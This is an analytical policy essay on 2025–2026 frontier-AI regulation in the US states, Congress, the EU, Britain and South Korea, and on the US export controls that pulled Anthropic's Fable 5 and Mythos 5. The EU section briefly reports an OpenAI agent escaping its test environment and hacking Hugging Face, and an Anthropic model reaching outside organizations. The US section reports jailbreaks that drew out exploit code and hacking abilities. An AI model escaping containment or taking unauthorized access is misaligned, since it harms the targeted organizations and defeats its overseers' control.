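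The order was a limited victory for the companies that wanted lighter rules. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue, but only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can override a valid state law. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could still make a state legislator hesitate to sponsor a bill that might cost the state money.

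### How New York softened the RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill's sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future later attacked in his race for Congress. It required large developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents. It also banned them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

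Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the RAISE Act. New York governors can also sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the act's text with that of California's law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). She signed the act in December, at least eight days after Trump's order, and the final amendments in March 2026.

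Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity," according to her memo, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That might justify clearer definitions or a more precise test of unreasonable risk, but it does not explain why she removed the release ban altogether.

The penalties fell in stages. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), capped the fine for a first violation at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion. The next version replaced the percentage with a flat $10 million, and the final law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

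It is less clear who removed the yearly audits and the whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both losses to the 2026 amendments, but MultiState reports that both were removed before the legislature passed the bill. Gounardes's summary of the bill in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) mentions neither, which supports MultiState's account. If MultiState is right, legislators had given up two important provisions before the governor began negotiating.

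The sponsors did win some things back. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further reporting rules. The amended law also covers catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from at least 100 in the original. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This is technically a condition on release, but any company can meet it by doing the paperwork.

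Gounardes called the result the strongest such law in the country. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety, as some in industry were trying to claim." Even so, the negotiations show how useful SB 53 had become to the industry. California legislators had already weakened that law, and New York's governor then had a ready-made text for weakening her own state's. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply with either the original or the weakened version.

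### Congress raises the price of preemption

In 2026, the White House continued to press Congress to override state AI laws. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

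House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups opposed it. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The Senate talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar stalled that September. As of December 6, Congress had not overridden any state's law on frontier models.

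Supporters of preemption had to offer more each time, and the industry would have received less.

| Attempt | What the states would have lost | What the industry would have accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Power to enforce most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five | Nothing; a few exemptions in the five-year version | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November and December 2025 | Power over AI laws, in the defense bill | No agreed federal rules | Leaders left it out |
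| June 2026 | Power over AI development for three years | Audits twice a year | No vote |
| September 2026 | Power over AI laws | A legal duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled |

By June the draft included audits, which both California and New York had dropped, and by September senators were discussing a power to stop a release, which both governors had refused. The existence of state laws may therefore have strengthened federal restraint, because companies that wanted to be rid of them had to give something in return. But the September offer came just after the news that AI models had hacked outside companies, and those incidents may have done more than the state laws to increase what companies had to concede.

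### Other readings of the pattern

Some opponents of preemption cared more about the states' powers than about AI. The Republican governors who wrote to Congress in 2025 did not want it to tell them what they could regulate, and this probably mattered in a Senate where four Republicans could defeat the ban. But House Democrats seem to have rejected the draft in June 2026 because of what the federal standard would contain. A belief in states' rights cannot explain their opposition, since Democrats often support federal rules that override state laws.

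Child safety also helps explain why Blackburn's compromise collapsed, but it explains less of what followed. Few politicians want to vote against parents' groups on this issue, and many state AI laws concern chatbots and children. If this had been the only obstacle, a well-written exemption should have removed it. Trump's order said that the federal law he wanted should leave child-safety laws alone, and the 2026 draft dealt with AI development, yet Congress still did not act.

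The companies may also have come to care less about preemption. Legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so compliance would require little extra from them. New York then copied most of California's definitions, which made it easier to comply with both laws. These developers therefore had less reason to push for preemption. Yet supporters of preemption made three more attempts in Congress after Newsom signed SB 53, and preemption remained Leading the Future's main aim, so at least part of the industry still cared a great deal. Companies also accepted the light rules only after legislators had removed the heavier ones, so their acceptance was partly a result of lobbying.

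Economic dependence can explain why states dropped some provisions. Legislatures in both California and New York voted to ban the release of dangerous models, and in both states the governor stopped the ban. This fits economic dependence because voters are more likely to blame a governor than a single legislator for a weak economy. But lobbying could also explain it, because persuading one governor is easier than persuading majorities in two chambers. Economic dependence also has difficulty explaining why the two laws are similar. Most of the major developers are in California, so New York had less investment to lose and would be expected to keep a stricter law.

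Competition with China explains little about the state bills. The original RAISE Act covered companies based on their spending on computing, and it also covered smaller models trained to imitate frontier ones. Governor Hochul's version uses revenue instead and leaves out the imitations. City & State points out that the spending test would have covered more companies from countries such as China, because those companies tend to have lower revenues. A governor worried about Chinese competitors would have had good reason to keep the spending test.

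Election spending cannot explain the veto of SB 1047 or the vote of July 2025, because both came before the AI committees existed. The committees did not win preemption in their first 16 months, despite having more than $100 million. They may have made Hochul or some legislators more cautious about the RAISE Act, but nothing in the negotiations shows that they did. The New York Senate passed the amendments to the act 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The vote is weak evidence about the senators' courage, since a senator could have supported the amendments because they weakened the law or because they were the only way to keep one.

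## Why governments without leading AI developers also held back

If governments hold back to protect their own AI companies and the investment that comes with them, those with little of either should restrain developers more. The European Union and the United Kingdom are the obvious test cases. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Relative to GDP, the American figure was still about three times as large.

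Neither place is a perfect test, because the French company Mistral trains general-purpose models and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, give information to companies that build on the models, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's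 threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the largest fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

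*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." The act is therefore a form of state restraint, although a weaker one than licensing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents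 insufficient.

The investigation may show how little the EU AI Act covers before a model goes on sale. Lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The AI Office is also small, with 36 staff in its model evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

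### What the simplification package changed

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744, the part that amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. Many of the rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have applied six days later. The table draws on the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and an analysis by Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates.

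| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 |
| Documentation by smaller companies | Simplified |
| AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
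| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Duties stayed on schedule |

The act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, so the delay mainly helped companies that build or use AI in areas such as hiring and health care. Frontier developers still had to meet the act's requirements for their models.

Part of the delay was practical. The technical standards that companies need to know whether a high-risk system complies were late. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025.

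### Who wanted weaker European rules

European companies and governments, like American ones, pressed for lighter rules. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France and Germany each had an AI developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models.

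Industry had more success with the code of practice, a voluntary document developers can follow to show they comply with the act. Companies helped draft it, and Birhane and colleagues report that each version was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Meta still refused to sign it. Birhane and colleagues also cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the act.

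Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank who did not work for an AI company, also supported simplification. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), written at the Commission's request, he argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed the growth of digital technology, and that it needed about €800 billion more investment a year. He identified overlapping technology rules as one of the obstacles. In September 2025 he proposed pausing the high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks, and the Commission proposed a delay two months later.

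The United States applied pressure through trade. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. In November, five days after the Commission had proposed its package, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that the EU would have to ease its digital rules if it wanted lower steel tariffs. Much of the American anger concerned rules for online platforms.

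The package looks more like Draghi's proposal than a concession to Washington. Most frontier developers are American, so a Commission trying to satisfy Trump would have had good reason to postpone their duties first. The threats could still have made European officials more willing to postpone something. On February 11, 2025, the day Vice President Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced that it was dropping a proposed law to help people harmed by AI sue, but officials would have needed more than a day to prepare that decision.

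### Britain's promised bill

The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. After Labour won, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). As of December 6, 2026, the government had not introduced such a bill.

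The British government instead concentrated on attracting investment. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended increasing public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and creating special zones where developers could build data centers faster. A month later, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed its AI bill to align with the Trump administration. In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement during Trump's state visit, and American companies promised to invest £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The pledges cover several years, but they far exceed the $4.5 billion of private AI investment that Britain received in 2024.

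The agreement was not legally binding, and the United States suspended it in December 2025. American officials were reportedly frustrated by British positions on trade, including a tax on large technology companies. The suspension showed British officials that Washington might withdraw cooperation on technology over a separate dispute.

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted. The government planned to legislate for an "AI Growth Lab," which Kendall, then technology secretary, described in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* as part of an effort to remove "regulatory barriers." Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the time, told Parliament that the government favored regulation "at the point of use," according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under that approach,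 existing regulators oversee what banks or hospitals do with AI, and nobody has the power to hold back a model.

In October 2026, with Narayan now in the cabinet, the government's language became firmer. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, while adding that no country could meet the challenge alone. On October 19 the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The amendment is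 broad enough that it could lead to serious restraint or very little, depending on the later regulations.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted the government to do more. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, and recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

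### Whether a law would cost Britain its access to models

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law on frontier AI on December 6. He told the BBC that the difficulty would be if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, and said that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

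Reynolds's answer concerned access to the newest models, which British companies and households want to buy and the government's AI Security Institute wants to test before their release. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, roughly three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit, but it depends on developers' cooperation. In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) disclosed that ministers had spent weeks talking to developers and the US government to keep the institute's early access. The Guardian reported that officials feared creating a regulator could put that access at risk.

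The EU's experience suggests that customers would probably keep their access. Its duties on frontier developers are stricter than anything Britain has proposed, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still dealing with its regulators. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so leaving Britain would cost a company less than leaving the EU, but it would still be expensive. If a testing law cost a developer £50 million a year and its annual profit in Britain were £500 million, leaving would save it £50 million but lose it £500 million. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs, said that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

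Early access is easier to lose, because developers give it voluntarily and could withdraw it without giving up any sales. A law could make early access compulsory for models sold in Britain, as the committee wanted. But the American government might object, and its export controls had led Anthropic to take models offline in June 2026. Britain's fear of retaliation is therefore reasonable, although it also gives a government that wants American investment a convenient argument against such a law.

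British ministers do sometimes confront American technology companies. In the October speech, Narayan praised a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent, a dispute with "the richest man in the world," and a planned social media ban for children under 16. The EU's new ban on similar images came in the same package that postponed other rules. Voters can easily understand the harms involved, and none of these measures would delay a frontier model.

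### South Korea's light penalties

South Korea passed a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare for safety incidents and report to the government. Officials can order a company to stop or correct a violation.

The penalties are very small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). A company that neglects its safety duties faces that fine only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so as of December 2026 companies faced almost no financial threat.

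South Korea has its own developers, including Naver and LG, and wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. A law that is formally binding but costs companies almost nothing suits a government with those ambitions. Japan, which has fewer frontier developers than the United States, adopted even lighter rules. Prabhakar and colleagues note that its 2025 AI law relies on guidance and public disclosure and has no penalties for private companies.

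### Timing, hopes and foreign pressure

The domestic-industry explanation partly fits the EU, which has few frontier developers and imposes binding duties that the United States lacks at the federal level. It does not fit Britain, which also has few frontier developers but legally requires less of developers than California does.

These cases differ more clearly in timing. The EU and South Korea passed their laws in 2024, before Trump returned to office, while Britain had only promised one. European companies that disliked the duties on general-purpose models then had to persuade the European Parliament and the member states to change existing law, whereas a British minister could abandon a promised bill by doing nothing. The difficulty of changing existing policy also helped American companies when they opposed new rules. It did not stop the EU from postponing its high-risk rules, though.

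The hope of investment can also make a government with a small AI industry as cautious as one with a large industry. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that foreign companies have most bargaining power before they build, because a finished mine or factory is hard to move. The same applies to data centers. Suppose a country receives £5 billion of AI investment a year and hopes for another £30 billion. If a law lowers the chance of getting that money by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is £3 billion, equal to 60% of what the country already receives. Britain's conduct fits this reasoning, although no published record shows that ministers made such a calculation.

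Foreign pressure is better documented in Britain than in the EU, because British ministers have cited the risk of losing access to models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may show how serious that risk is. If the clause passes, officials use it to inspect American developers, and the AI Security Institute still receives models before release, Reynolds's argument against a wider law will be much harder to defend.

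## The US government's interventions in model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. Most of the explanations would not have predicted these interventions. President Trump opposed AI regulation, the companies were lobbying at record levels, their investment supported growth, and officials feared losing to China.

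### An order that ruled out licensing

The administration began to reconsider its approach in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other White House officials objected.

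On June 2, Trump signed a milder policy, the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Axios credits David Sacks with securing that clause.

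A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft also ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* noted. The signed order let developers decline to take part, so it did not restrain them.

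### How an export rule stopped a domestic product

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a license to give any foreigner access to either model.

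The letter did not mention American customers, but they lost access too. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so Lutnick's requirement covered foreign users in the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone or risk penalties, which reportedly included criminal charges (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for all customers that night.

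According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a particular company to get a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia will get the company's product. Officials can do this in a private letter, without issuing a public rule.

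Nobody had used these powers in this way before. The department had previously claimed control over models' weights but not over models themselves. It had also said, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls lasted 18 days, which left a court little time to rule.

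| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump orders a voluntary testing framework | Executive order |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 | Second letter to Anthropic |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | None; the government made a request |
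| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Third letter to Anthropic |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | None needed |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 | None published |
| August | Administration finishes the testing framework but keeps it secret | June 2 order |

### What officials and Anthropic said

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. An official gave a more specific reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which was that another company had said it could jailbreak the model, or get around its safeguards. The administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until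 national security agencies had strengthened their own defenses.

The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the code. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop Chinese spies from getting what Amazon's technique produced, because they could get it from other models.

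Officials described a much more serious breach, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two products shared a model, so only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Even a minor jailbreak could reasonably have worried officials who expected a worse one to follow.

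The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. Officials told Fox Business that the company had not taken their concerns seriously and had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials at first gave no details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

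Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing center, considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong."

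Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the same testing center, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, the only source for the center's opinion, the center already thought the original safeguards were strong. If so, its assessment would not obviously justify the letter.

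Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported giving the government the power to block a model under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," but said the government's letter did not meet that standard.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because it had insisted on limits to how the military could use its models. The Pentagon considered Anthropic's technology too risky for the government to use, and since February it had been trying to have the company designated a "supply chain risk." By mid-June, another department considered the technology too risky for foreigners to use.

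### OpenAI's limited release

Two weeks after the letter, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

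OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. In OpenAI's own tests, the model could identify bugs in web browsers but could not carry out a complete attack on them unaided.

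The request was not legally binding, so it falls narrowly outside the definition of state restraint. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market. In July, Kessler made the threat explicit when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

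Critics on the left and right have called the result a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on June 26 that the "voluntary" program had turned out to work as compulsory approval, confirming an earlier prediction.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has developed the argument furthest. His paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the government's steps had together created a licensing system, though no single step had done so. It said the government was now setting the standards for new models and deciding who got them early and when companies could release them to everyone. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner's October 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, listed what the public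 still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The comparison with licensing accurately describes what officials can do. But applicants for an ordinary license usually know the criteria and can appeal a refusal. A developer that ignores the June order breaks no law, so the government would have to stop it with another export letter, whose legality is doubtful. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

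The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers had read it by then, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out. Sacks had opposed licensing because he thought it would favor the largest companies, and a secret procedure that only those companies have read could have the same effect.

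The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September. The pages revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center were informally answering to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

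Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. The same reasoning doesn't apply to basic facts such as who makes the decision, how long it may take and whether a company can appeal.

### How the explanations fare

Industry lobbying is a much better explanation for the June order than for what followed. The access period fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed version, closer to the 14 days that some in the industry wanted. Ten days later, Lutnick used a power that the order's ban on licensing did not cover. Companies that had bet heavily on Trump were reeling, and some in the industry missed Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying did not protect it, and the company continued to expand that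 lobbying afterwards.

A company's access to officials may even have led to the restriction. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Kessler would not confirm or deny this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had no obvious reason to want them withdrawn.

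Election spending explains little about these interventions, because Congress did not vote on them and Trump cannot run again. Political donations do not seem to have protected companies from the executive branch, since OpenAI could not release GPT-5.6 freely even though its president was one of the four main donors to Leading the Future.

The episode counts partly against the explanation from economic dependence. The restrictions were short and did not stop anyone from building data centers. If a new model earns $12 billion a year more than the one it replaces, withdrawing it for 18 days costs about $600 million, which a large developer can survive. An official told Axios that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. But a government mainly protecting investment would have avoided sending private letters that take effect the same day, because investors cannot plan around them.

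Competition with China can be used to argue for or against the controls. Lutnick presented them as a way to keep a dangerous tool from Chinese and Russian spies, much as chip export rules are supposed to deny China computing power. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs. The letter's breadth does not show whether spies were the main concern, because a spy could use somebody else's account. But the same bureau's record gives reason to doubt that foreign rivals are its first concern. By mid-July it had gone about nine months without blacklisting another foreign organization, its longest pause since 2008, according to a count that S&P Global cites.

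The explanation from beliefs and institutions fits these interventions best. It predicts that officials will act when events change their minds and someone has the authority to act alone. Mythos was such an event. Hassett's proposal and the May draft both came before the dispute over Fable 5, so some officials were already worried about models' hacking abilities. Chesterman (2026) also noted in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that cybersecurity concerns after Mythos seemed to be changing governments' calculations. Lutnick could then act without Congress or even a review by other departments.

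Officials came to fear what hackers could do with a model, but there is little sign that they also came to fear losing control of one. Three months later, Trump was still calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### Security, punishment or discretion

Officials may have put security ahead of economic interests, or they may have used security as an excuse to punish a company they disliked. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) wrote that the main question after June 12 was whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and that the limits on GPT-5.6 answered it.

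The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are good, though not conclusive, evidence that the government's treatment of Anthropic was motivated by security concerns rather than a wish to punish the company. Suppose an observer initially considers the two motives equally likely, and thinks officials worried about security would have an 80% chance of restricting a similar OpenAI model, while officials out to punish Anthropic would have only a 20% chance. After the government restricts GPT-5.6, the probability of the security motive rises from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. Someone who thinks the government might have restricted OpenAI to make its treatment of Anthropic look fair would use a figure higher than 20% and draw a weaker conclusion.

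The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. It sent OpenAI a request before launch, but it sent Anthropic an order, with threats of penalties, after its models were on sale. The difference could reflect Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, or it could be how the government treats a company that does not agree to a pause. Prior cooperation does not explain it, because both companies had worked with the government before launch. A campaign to cripple Anthropic would probably not have ended in such a quick settlement, although the company had to make promises that went well beyond fixing one jailbreak.

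Restraint may also have returned in a form that leaves decisions to individual officials. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued that the June order continued the administration's habit of governing by broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rules. This claim is about method, so it is compatible with either motive, and the evidence for it is strong. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on June 26, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Nvidia chip deals were also arrangements with particular companies.

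Several kinds of evidence could distinguish these explanations. A technical assessment written before June 12 that found a serious danger in Fable 5 would support the security explanation. Messages in which officials connected the letter to the Pentagon dispute would support the punishment explanation. If the administration published clear criteria and followed them even when it disliked the result, that would weaken the claim about discretion.

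Future releases could also help show what motivates officials. If a company on good terms with the White House built a model with Fable 5's hacking abilities and weaker safeguards, officials motivated by security should hold it back for at least as long as they did Fable 5. A longer delay would also show how much economic cost they would accept. The two restrictions each lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show this.

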